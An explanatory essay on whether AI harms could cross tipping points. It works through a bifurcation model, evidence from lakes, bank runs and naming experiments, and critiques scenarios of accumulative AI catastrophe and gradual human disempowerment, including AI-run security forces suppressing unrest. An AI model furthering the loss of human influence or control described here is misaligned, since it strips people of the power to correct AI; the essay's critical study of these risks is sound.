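# Tipping points in AI harms: can gradual damage become sudden and permanent?

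## What a tipping point is and why it matters for AI risk

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small change moves a system into a different state because the system's own feedback amplifies the change. According to *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), the political scientist Morton Grodzins coined the term in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white families began to leave an American neighbourhood in large numbers. Ecologists and climate scientists later applied it to lakes, forests and ice sheets. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could push parts of society past tipping points. Candidates include public trust in recordings and news, skills that people stop practising, and institutions that come to depend on a few shared models.

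Whether AI harm has a tipping point affects how much time there is to correct a mistake. If harm grows in step with AI use, a society can watch the damage build and reduce it by cutting back. But if harm stays small up to some level of use and then jumps, the early damage is a poor guide to what comes next, and returning to the earlier level of use may not restore the earlier state.

Much of the case for calm about AI rests on the expectation that it will spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because people and organisations can change only so fast. Slow spread leaves time to react, as regulators did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably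 played a part. They brought in new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. This argument works well for harms that grow in step with use but less well for tipping points, because a system that drifts slowly towards a threshold still crosses it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that slow change is safe. They list the erosion of social trust among the systemic risks of AI, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience against diffuse risks too. But resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and adapt, and a system near a tipping point has lost that capacity.

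### Feedback and a worked example

Feedback occurs when a change has effects that either strengthen it (reinforcing feedback) or weaken it (damping feedback). For example, when a local newspaper loses readers, it has less money for reporting, so the paper gets worse and loses more readers. But the loss may also alarm the owner, who hires better editors and wins some readers back. Regulation, competition and relearning can all damp harms from AI. Tipping becomes possible when reinforcing feedback is stronger than damping feedback over some range.

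A single equation is enough to show how this works:

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Let x be the health of an institution, say a newspaper, and c its outside support, such as subsidies, goodwill and a supply of trained reporters. The left side is the speed at which health changes. The term x is the reinforcing feedback: a healthy paper (x above zero) attracts what makes it healthier, and an ailing one (x below zero) drives those things away. The term −x³ is the damping. It is very small near zero but outweighs the other terms far from it, which keeps health from rising or falling without limit.

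The equation illustrates the idea but does not model any real institution. Nobody has measured x or c for a newspaper or a court. Krueger, Halder and colleagues review such changes in fields from magnetism to energy policy in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026). They warn that reducing a social system to a few variables can miss important dynamics.

With c = 0, health stops changing at three values, 1, 0 and −1, because x − x³ is zero there. If the paper's health drops from 1 to 0.9, its rate of change is about +0.17, so it climbs back. If it rises to 1.1, the rate is about −0.23, so it falls back. Health also returns to −1 after a small change, but it moves away from 0. From 0.1 it rises to 1, and from −0.1 it falls to −1. So there are two stable states, a good one at 1 and a bad one at −1, with a boundary at 0.

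As support falls, the good state drifts down and the boundary drifts up until they merge. This happens where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero, at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Substituting that into c = x³ − x gives c = −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. Below that level of support the good state no longer exists, and health slides from about 0.58 to about −1.15. Mathematicians call the merger a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

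Raising support back to slightly above −0.385 does not undo the slide, because the bad state exists there too and the paper is now in it. By symmetry, the bad state vanishes only when c rises above about +0.385. Between those two values either state is possible, and which one the paper is in depends on its history. This is called hysteresis, which means that returning the cause to its earlier level does not restore the earlier state. Krueger and colleagues trace the word to work on magnetised iron. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which measured such a loop in simulated populations of AI agents, likens it to the snap of a bent ruler. The equation is standard. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) use it in different units in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, as 3x − x³ + λ, where both stable states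 exist for λ between −2 and +2.

"Threshold" here can mean either the level of support at which a state disappears or the level of health below which the paper will not recover at a given level of support. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) reserves "tipping point" for the critical level of the outside parameter and "threshold" for the boundary between the states, but notes that many writers use the words interchangeably.

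### Harm that follows adoption and harm that jumps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI drains support from the newspaper, and that every ten percentage points of AI adoption take 0.05 off c. The equation then gives these resting places for health, rounded to two decimals:

| AI adoption | Support c | Good state | Boundary | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
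| 20% | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −1.05 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −1.09 |
| 60% | −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 |
| 80% | −0.4 | none | none | −1.16 |

Up to 60% adoption, the damage looks like adoption-proportional harm, meaning harm that rises roughly in step with how much people use AI. Extending the last step in a straight line would give a total loss of about 0.31 at 80%, but the actual loss is 2.16. This is threshold-triggered harm, which stays small until use passes some level and then jumps. Cutting adoption from 80% back to zero only moves the paper up the right-hand column to −1.00, so it ends up ailing even with no AI use.

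The two kinds of harm can look alike at low levels of use, where data may fit a straight line well and still contain little information about whether a fold lies ahead. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of skills that people hand over to AI, likewise argues that small steps in AI capability can set off a jump that is "invisible to linear risk assessments".

Adoption is also the wrong measure for some harms, because an attacker who misuses AI can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their argument about slow diffusion concerns the labour market.

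### Four ways to tip

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sort tipping by cause: slow loss of stability, random noise, or change too fast for the system to follow. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, add single large shocks and several less familiar causes, and expect any real case to involve more than one.

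The newspaper undergoes **slow loss of stability** as its support, c, declines. The good state disappears at the same value of c however slowly c falls, but the collapse that follows takes time. With support held at −0.4, just past the fold, health takes about 17 units of time to fall from 1 to 0, whereas at c = 0 a small disturbance to the healthy newspaper mostly fades within half a unit. If support returns to 0 before health falls to 0, the newspaper recovers completely. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about ecosystems, particularly coral reefs, where quick action can rescue a system that has already begun to tip. Near the fold, the newspaper also recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is the basis for the best-known proposals for early warning.

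**Random noise** can tip a system even while its support stays constant. Health, x, is like the position of a ball in a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2 − cx, with a valley at each stable state and a ridge at the boundary between them. The ridge is 0.25 above the good valley at c = 0, but only about 0.025 above it at c = −0.3. When the noise is weak, the logarithm of the average wait before a crossing grows in proportion to the ridge's height, so a ridge one-tenth as high makes the wait vastly shorter. Noise can also carry the paper back, since the good state still exists, but at c = −0.3 the ridge is about 0.62 above the bad valley, so the wait is much longer.

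**A large shock** can push a system across the boundary in one step, as noise can by chance. Suppose a scandal lowers the newspaper's health by 0.6. At c = 0, health drops from 1 to 0.4, which is above the boundary, and the newspaper recovers. At c = −0.3, the same scandal lowers health from 0.79 to 0.19, which is below the boundary at 0.34, and the newspaper slides to the bad state. A shock that pushes an already weakened system over a threshold is called a trigger. The accumulative risk described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows this pattern, with many smaller AI harms weakening the system. Shocks can also add up if they come close together. Two scandals of 0.6 with no time to recover between them leave even the well-supported newspaper at −0.2, below the boundary.

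**Rate-induced tipping** occurs when conditions change faster than the system can adapt, even though a slower change of the same size would have done no harm. Moving c quickly does not produce it in the newspaper equation. As long as c stays above −0.385, health at 0.58 is always rising, so a paper that starts in the good state never falls below that level. The good state itself has to move. Let m be the standard that the paper must meet, for instance the quality of the forgeries that its fact-checkers have to catch, and let x now be its ability, so that what counts is the lead y = x − m:

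dx/dt = c + (x − m) − (x − m)³

If m rises at a steady speed r, the lead obeys dy/dt = (c − r) + y − y³, which is the original equation with the support c reduced by r. At c = 0, the paper keeps pace as long as r is below 0.385. Above that speed it falls behind, and it stays behind even if the standard then stops rising, because both states exist again and it is in the bad one. In 2011, Ashwin and colleagues used the same change of viewpoint on a simpler equation and also found a critical rate above which the system fails to track its target.

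Slow diffusion of AI helps protect against rate-induced tipping. It protects against a gradual loss of stability only if someone notices the decline and restores support in time. It also gives random fluctuations more time to tip a weakened system.

### Sudden, self-reinforcing, irreversible

In ordinary speech, a tipping point is a change that is sudden, reinforces itself and cannot be undone. Each of these properties can occur without the other two. A newspaper whose only server fails goes offline at once, but no feedback is involved and nothing is permanently lost, since the newspaper returns when the server does. An infection that leaves no immunity reinforces itself whenever each case causes more than one new case on average. In the simplest model, if that average is just above one, the infection spreads slowly to a small share of the population, and it dies out once the average drops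 below one. An archive that throws away its only copies one box at a time suffers a permanent loss that is neither sudden nor self-reinforcing.

An abrupt change can be fully reversible, as when water freezes and its density changes suddenly. Krueger and colleagues reviewed eleven cases and concluded that abruptness, hysteresis and irreversibility do not typically occur together.

Definitions of a tipping point differ in which properties they require. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) recounts how Malcolm Gladwell's popular 2000 book made speed part of the idea, and how climate scientists later relaxed that requirement because some parts of the climate respond slowly. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), a report on tipping in the climate and in society, requires change that perpetuates itself beyond a threshold, but allows that change to be slow or reversible. This definition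 is sensible for AI too, because self-perpetuation, speed and permanence need separate evidence. Evidence that reliance on AI feeds on itself would support calling it a tipping point, but would not show that any resulting loss will be quick or permanent.

Hysteresis is also weaker than irreversibility. The ailing newspaper does recover if support climbs past +0.385, so its decline is irreversible only if no one is able and willing to pay for that much support. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), which models what temporary reliance on AI does to human capacity, also separates hysteresis from slow recovery. A newspaper that was recovering slowly might need ten years after its support returned, whereas one with hysteresis would never recover at that level of support.

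Whether damage is gradual or sudden can depend on how similar a system's parts are. Krueger and colleagues describe a standard model from materials physics, a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When one fibre breaks, the rest take on its share of the load. If the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail with no cascade beforehand. If their strengths vary widely, the stronger fibres take up the load, damage accumulates gradually and there is no single catastrophic threshold. If their strengths vary moderately, the bundle fails in bursts that grow larger as it nears collapse.

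## Systems where tipping points have been shown to exist

The newspaper equation has two stable states by design, but researchers have measured few real systems well enough to show that they have two stable states. Shallow lakes, bank runs and social conventions are among the best-studied cases. The evidence for lakes comes mostly from field records, for bank runs mostly from theory, and for conventions from a controlled experiment.

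### Shallow lakes

A shallow lake can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or turbid, with algae and stirred-up mud. Phosphorus from sewage and farmland feeds the algae. *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues, 1993) describes how plants and clear water reinforce each other. Plants hold down the sediment, compete with algae for nutrients, and shelter tiny algae-eating animals from fish. This keeps the water clear, which lets light reach the plants. In turbid water the plants get too little light, and without plants, wind and bottom-feeding fish keep the mud stirred up.

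A simplified version of their argument shows how this loop produces hysteresis. Suppose plants die once turbidity passes a critical level, and turbidity rises in proportion to phosphorus but is half as high in a lake with plants. A lake with plants stays clear until phosphorus reaches some level P. Past P the plants die and turbidity doubles. Plants can return only once phosphorus falls to P/2, because above that level a lake without them is too turbid. Between P/2 and P, the lake can be clear or turbid, depending on its history. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, a study using a much more detailed model, also found that clear water often returns only at a lower phosphorus load than the one at which it disappeared.

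Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which averages 1.5 metres deep, seems to fit this pattern. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of data from the lake in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication* (2007). Stoneworts, the plants that had covered much of the bottom, disappeared around 1970, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 water managers cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two thirds. Phosphorus and algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up sediment. The stoneworts began to return only around 1990, when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre. The whole lake cleared in 1996, after fishing had cut the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

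Nobody measured the stoneworts before 1969, so Ibelings and colleagues inferred their extent from counts of the birds that ate them. Several other things changed during the lake's recovery, including a run of severe winters and flushing with cleaner water. Ibelings and colleagues concluded that field data alone cannot prove that a lake has two stable states.

Lakes that change state without a change in nutrients avoid some of these problems. Scheffer and colleagues describe 14 gravel-pit lakes at Great Linford in England. The lakes excavated under water started out turbid with silt, while those excavated dry started out clear. Decades later the two groups still differed. In 1987 managers removed some of the fish from one of the turbid lakes. The water cleared, and large weed beds grew where there had been none for 25 years. Scheffer and colleagues thought the case for two states was strong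 enough to guide lake management, but warned that a good fit with the theory did not prove the theory.

Thirty years later, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, including Erik Jeppesen, a co-author of the 1993 paper, tested the theory on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States (*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, 2023). They first simulated lakes with and without two states. Averaging over several years smooths out yearly fluctuations, so lakes with two states should separate into two clusters, and a single line relating nutrients to algae should fit the averages no better than it fits single years. The real lakes formed one cluster, and the line fitted the averages better. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in the averages. Davidson and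 colleagues also report that lakes cleared by removing fish usually turn turbid again within five to ten years unless nutrients fall too.

This weakens the case for lakes in general, but it does not settle the case of Lake Veluwe. The algae there fell soon after phosphorus did, as Davidson and colleagues would expect. The plants and water clarity lagged, but Davidson and colleagues measured only algae. They do, however, cite studies in which plants and fish took 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. With a lag that long, Lake Veluwe could have been recovering slowly, with no second stable state. Both sides accept that plants and clear water reinforce each other, but they disagree about whether this feedback is strong enough to hold a lake in one state for decades.

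Laboratory populations give cleaner evidence. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, count experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria among the best demonstrations of folds in living systems. Yeast grows poorly when there are too few cells, so a sparse population can die out in conditions where a dense one survives.

### Bank runs

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model in which a sound bank can fail simply because its customers expect it to. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

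Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that pay $2 per dollar after two years, but return only the original dollar if the bank ends them after one. Twenty of the depositors will need their money after one year, and nobody knows in advance who they are. The bank therefore lets anyone withdraw $1.25 after one year, and those who wait share whatever the remaining projects pay after two. If only the 20 withdraw, the bank ends $25 worth of projects. The other $75 grows to $150, and the 80 who waited get about $1.88 each. A sufficiently cautious person prefers this to investing alone, which would pay $1 to those who need their money after one year and $2 to everyone else.

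Each person who withdraws early takes out more than they put in, so every withdrawal leaves less for those who wait:

| People who withdraw early | Money still invested | Paid to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $75 | $1.88 |
| 40 | $50 | $1.67 |
| 60 | $25 | $1.25 |
| 70 | $12.50 | $0.83 |
| 80 | $0 | $0 |

A depositor who does not need the money should wait if she expects fewer than 60 others to withdraw. If she expects more than 60, she should withdraw too, which worsens the position of everyone still waiting. So there are two stable outcomes. In one, only the 20 who need their money withdraw, and the bank survives. In the other, everyone tries to withdraw, the first 80 in the queue get $1.25 and the last 20 get nothing. The bank's projects are equally good in both outcomes, and only the depositors' expectations differ.

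Deposit insurance prevents a run. If the government guarantees $1.88 to everyone who waits, waiting is better than withdrawing, whatever the others do. Only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, so the government never has to pay. This depends on depositors believing the guarantee, which is easier when the guarantor can raise taxes. The bank could instead prevent a run by stopping payments after the twentieth withdrawal, but only if it knows how many people need cash. If 30 people need cash, ten of them won't get it.

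The model shows that a sound bank can suffer a run, but not how often this happens. Real runs usually follow bad news about a bank, so economists disagree about how many failed banks would have survived without the run. Federal deposit insurance began in the United States in 1934, and bank failures fell from thousands a year to dozens. But many of the weakest banks had already closed by then and the economy was recovering, so insurance does not explain the whole drop. A drawback of insurance is that depositors have less reason to watch what their bank does with their money.

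### Social conventions

Unlike researchers who study lakes and banks, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, could set the pressure on the system themselves. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Then a committed minority, who were working with the researchers, began typing a different name and never switched back.

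In the five groups where the committed minority made up 21% or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with larger minorities, 72% to 100% of the other players switched when the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them switched when it was 31%. One pair of groups differed by a single committed player, and most of the others switched only in the group with the extra player.

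Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a simple rule, which correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. Each player remembers roughly the last 12 names that partners used and picks the most common. Let C be the committed share of the group and p the share of the other players who use the new name. The chance that a random partner uses it is then

f = C + (1 − C)p

A player adopts the new name if it fills at least seven of the 12 memories, or half the time if it fills exactly six. In a large group that has settled, the chance of adopting it must equal p. With C at 20%, p settles at about 2%, because f is only 21% and the new name rarely fills seven of the 12 memories. With C at 24%, p settles at about 7%. At about 24.2%, this low solution disappears and the new name spreads to nearly everyone. This is a fold like the one in the newspaper equation, and Centola and colleagues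 found the same 24.2% when they simulated large populations.

The rule also implies hysteresis. Once everyone uses the new name, removing the committed players changes nothing, because everyone's memory contains only that name. Bringing back the old name would take a new minority of about 24% committed to it. The experiment did not test this, because the committed players kept pushing the new name until each game ended (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). In two of the five trials, they had also helped to establish the old name.

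The 25% figure does not apply to society at large, as Centola and colleagues stress. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, and the players had no stake in a name beyond ten cents a round. In simulations, the threshold rises to about 40% if players remember their last 100 interactions, and it falls below 10% if they value the new name twice as much as the old one. The experiment is good evidence that a threshold can exist where people gain by matching one another, but it gives little indication of where the threshold would be in other settings.

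### Three tests for a tipping point

These cases suggest three questions to ask of any claimed tipping point, including one in AI harms:

1. Is there a measured reinforcing feedback that outweighs the damping ones?
2. Have researchers observed two different states under the same outside conditions?
3. Does the way back differ from the way in?

A feedback loop can amplify a change without tipping anything, so finding one is not enough to pass the feedback test. Suppose a newspaper loses 10 readers, and the cuts that follow drive away another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total loss approaches 20. If the first cuts drive away 12 readers instead, and each later round is also larger than the last, the loss grows until something else stops it. Researchers therefore have to measure how much further change each round causes after regulation, competition and other damping responses have had their effect.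 In the bank example, the payoffs determine the exact point at which withdrawals become self-sustaining. Researchers still dispute how strong the feedback is in lakes.

Two states under the same conditions are hard to observe in the field, because two lakes or two countries always differ in other ways. The naming game comes closest to showing two such states. Its rules and payoffs favoured no particular name, and the committed players pushed names that had often become conventions in earlier studies.

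Testing for hysteresis requires returning the cause to its earlier level and waiting long enough to rule out slow recovery. Lake Veluwe had both a cut in phosphorus and decades of monitoring, but whether it showed hysteresis is still open to argument. The test will be harder to run on AI harms, because it needs a case in which people used AI heavily and then cut back.

Ecologists use similar criteria. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists five signs of a tipping point: an abrupt shift, a reinforcing feedback, a gradual change in outside conditions, two clusters of states, and hysteresis. An abrupt shift is often the easiest to see, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an abrupt cause can produce one without a tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of North American vegetation, which changed rapidly at the end of the last ice age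 because the climate did. They also cite an argument that apparent regime shifts in Pacific krill came from the krill closely following El Niño and related ocean changes.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose trust in online video drops sharply in the month when a free, convincing video generator appears. People may simply be responding to a sudden increase in fakes. Trust should then recover if platforms learn to remove them. If trust keeps falling while the number of fakes holds steady, a reinforcing feedback loop becomes a more plausible explanation, but researchers would still have to find and measure it.

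## Scenario arguments that small AI harms add up to collapse

Researchers cannot raise and lower AI use across a whole society to test for a tipping point. The case that AI harms could add up to a catastrophe therefore rests largely on scenarios, which are imagined chains of events. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if every step is plausible, but it gives little idea of how likely the outcome is. Two scenarios have drawn much of the attention, one ending in sudden collapse and the other in a slow loss of human control.

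### Many small harms and a trigger

Most writing about catastrophe from AI assumes what the philosopher Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis: a system far more capable than people causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual illustration is an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Her accumulative hypothesis arrives at an equally bad outcome by another route. It has four premises:

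1. AI systems of many kinds cause harms that are each too small to threaten civilisation, such as disinformation, security breaches and job losses.
2. These harms build up and weaken the resilience of economic, political and military systems.
3. These systems depend on one another, so damage in one spreads to the others and can come back larger.
4. Once the systems are weak enough, a modest trigger sets off failures from which civilisation cannot recover.

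If all four premises hold, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without anyone building a superintelligent system. The first is the easiest to accept. The second needs more than a list of harms, because harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. The fourth needs separate support for its two claims, that the collapse would be sudden and that it would be permanent.

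Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the story, forged recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

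Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable from AI-driven manipulation, collapse. Riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story illustrates how such harms could worsen one another, but its trigger is large. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, just as a big enough scandal would sink even a well-supported newspaper in the equation from the first section. The story supports the accumulative hypothesis in particular only if a society without the earlier damage would have survived the same attack. Distrust would plausibly slow the recovery, but it is much less clear that it would prevent it.

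Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence for the third premise but weak evidence for the fourth, because most economies recovered within a few years, and the connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines and money.

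Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work. She suggests that researchers could set them using risk assessments, the history of AI, expert judgement and continuous monitoring, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. Until someone estimates a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, since any amount of harm that has not yet caused a collapse is compatible with it. She sees the model's complexity as an advantage because it encourages regulators to track harms across many sectors and share what they find. That is a good reason to monitor harms, but a record of growing harm would not by itself show that a collapse was near.

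### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to collapse that needs no trigger. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, possibly while output grows and services improve. The argument starts from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people.

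Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the groups whose support they need. Culture needs people too, because ideas have always spread through human minds, so a belief system that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them.

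AI could weaken all of these ties. Firms that insist on human decisions may lose business to firms that don't. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in schools. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep a harmful ideology alive with few human followers. One feedback loop could start before the technology is ready. If employers and students expect AI to take over an occupation, they invest less in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

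Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check. The state can regulate companies and the public can vote out bad governments, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with a tax on AI profits. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, people cannot go back to their old jobs or threaten to strike.

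A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this reinforcement would have to be to cause collapse. Suppose people's influence over the economy falls by 10 points out of 100, and each point lost there reduces their influence over the state by 0.8 points, and vice versa. They lose 8 points of influence over the state, which reduces their influence over the economy by another 6.4, and so on. Their total loss of economic influence levels off at about 28 points, or 10/(1 − 0.64). If each point lost led to a loss of 1.2 points instead of 0.8, each round's loss would be 1.44 times the previous one, and the losses would continue until people had little influence left.

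Kulveit and colleagues explain why losses in one system would spread to another, but they do not estimate how much. They list where any tipping points lie as an open research question. They suggest measures including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

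"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because people would also lose the means of reversing it. Strikes work because employers need workers. Revolts can succeed because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI-run security force might obey, and might also detect the unrest before it spread. People would have little bargaining power if institutions no longer needed them. This goes beyond hysteresis, because anyone who wanted to push the system back would lack the power to do so.

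The argument is strongest for a world in which AI can do nearly everything, including policing and fighting. Before then, people still have leverage, and those whose work AI cannot do may even gain some. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe. This is a threshold-triggered harm of the kind described earlier, but the collapse comes from running out of tasks that only people can do and does not require a feedback loop.

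People could also lose power without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence over the countries they live in. They think the absolute kind could lead to human extinction, but that people can still prevent either kind.

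### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, so society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone resists. He thinks this is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

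He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of job protection and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government can intervene more directly in how companies use AI. These differences make a permanent, global loss of control less likely.

Jedlička's description of the two scenarios is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative route as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she notes that damping feedback may contain a crisis up to some point. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and revolt, and argue that AI would weaken them. But neither paper estimates how strong these responses would be, so their conclusion that reinforcing feedback would outweigh them is an assumption.

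Resistance could change the outcome in the invented example above. In the runaway case, every point of influence lost in one system causes a loss of 1.2 points in the other. If strikes, protests and new laws block half of each effect, the 1.2 becomes 0.6, and an initial loss of 10 points grows to only about 16. But strikes and votes depend on the influence that people are losing. If resistance later blocks only a tenth of each effect, the 1.2 becomes 1.08, and each round trip adds a loss about 17% larger than the last, so the total keeps growing. Resistance would have to come early, while institutions still need people, and preserve enough influence to keep working.

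History does not settle whether popular resistance to AI would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and that mechanisation went ahead. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, possibly permanently. Differences between countries may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in countries where people have the least say. Neither side has established how much a country would lose by restricting AI.

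Conflict can also be part of the collapse, as riots and wars are in Kasirzadeh's story. Jedlička imagines a society split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom to it, and he warns that this polarisation could reinforce itself. So the opposition that prevented a gradual loss of control might also trigger a sudden breakdown.

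For these reasons, the objection makes the smooth versions of both scenarios less likely but does not rule them out. Jedlička does not claim that damping feedback will be strong enough to do that. He allows that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that events could follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

He himself proposes that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the idea that AI will at some point begin to advance explosively. If enough people became convinced that the technological singularity was close, they might act as though it had begun, and their actions could change how companies and governments develop AI. Fear of the technology might even lead governments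 to stop it, which would make the prediction false.

Jedlička illustrates the effect of expectations with a bank run, where the payoffs determine the tipping point. We have no comparable way to work out how many people would have to expect advanced AI before a society tipped, or what they would then do. Jedlička says the timing and character of such a break are hard to predict, and he treats his historical parallels as aids to thinking. A social singularity is a plausible way for a society to tip, but nobody has yet specified the feedback well enough to test it.

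### Slow adoption and the capacity to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on damping feedback, but mostly from the ordinary workings of institutions. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports this with the history of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators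 good reason to move slowly.

They say that their focus on systemic risks roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, and that the accumulative kind deserves more attention. But her scenario still depends heavily on attackers, while they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also think the accumulated harm could be extremely serious but is unlikely to be existential. So they accept much of her first two premises but reject the conclusion she draws from all four.

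How well institutions adapt depends on whether people can tell what is causing the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car fails, the cause is usually clear and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of trust or skill looks more like the social media case, because it has many possible causes and no single moment at which someone has to respond.

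Adaptation also takes political effort. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls the US government's work on resilience so far "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and local governments to act together, whereas a single executive order can restrict a few AI companies. The essay makes a good case that resilience would help, but also gives reasons to doubt that governments will build enough of it.

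*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because both Narayanan and Kapoor's account and the model in which wages rise and then collapse predict a gradual start.

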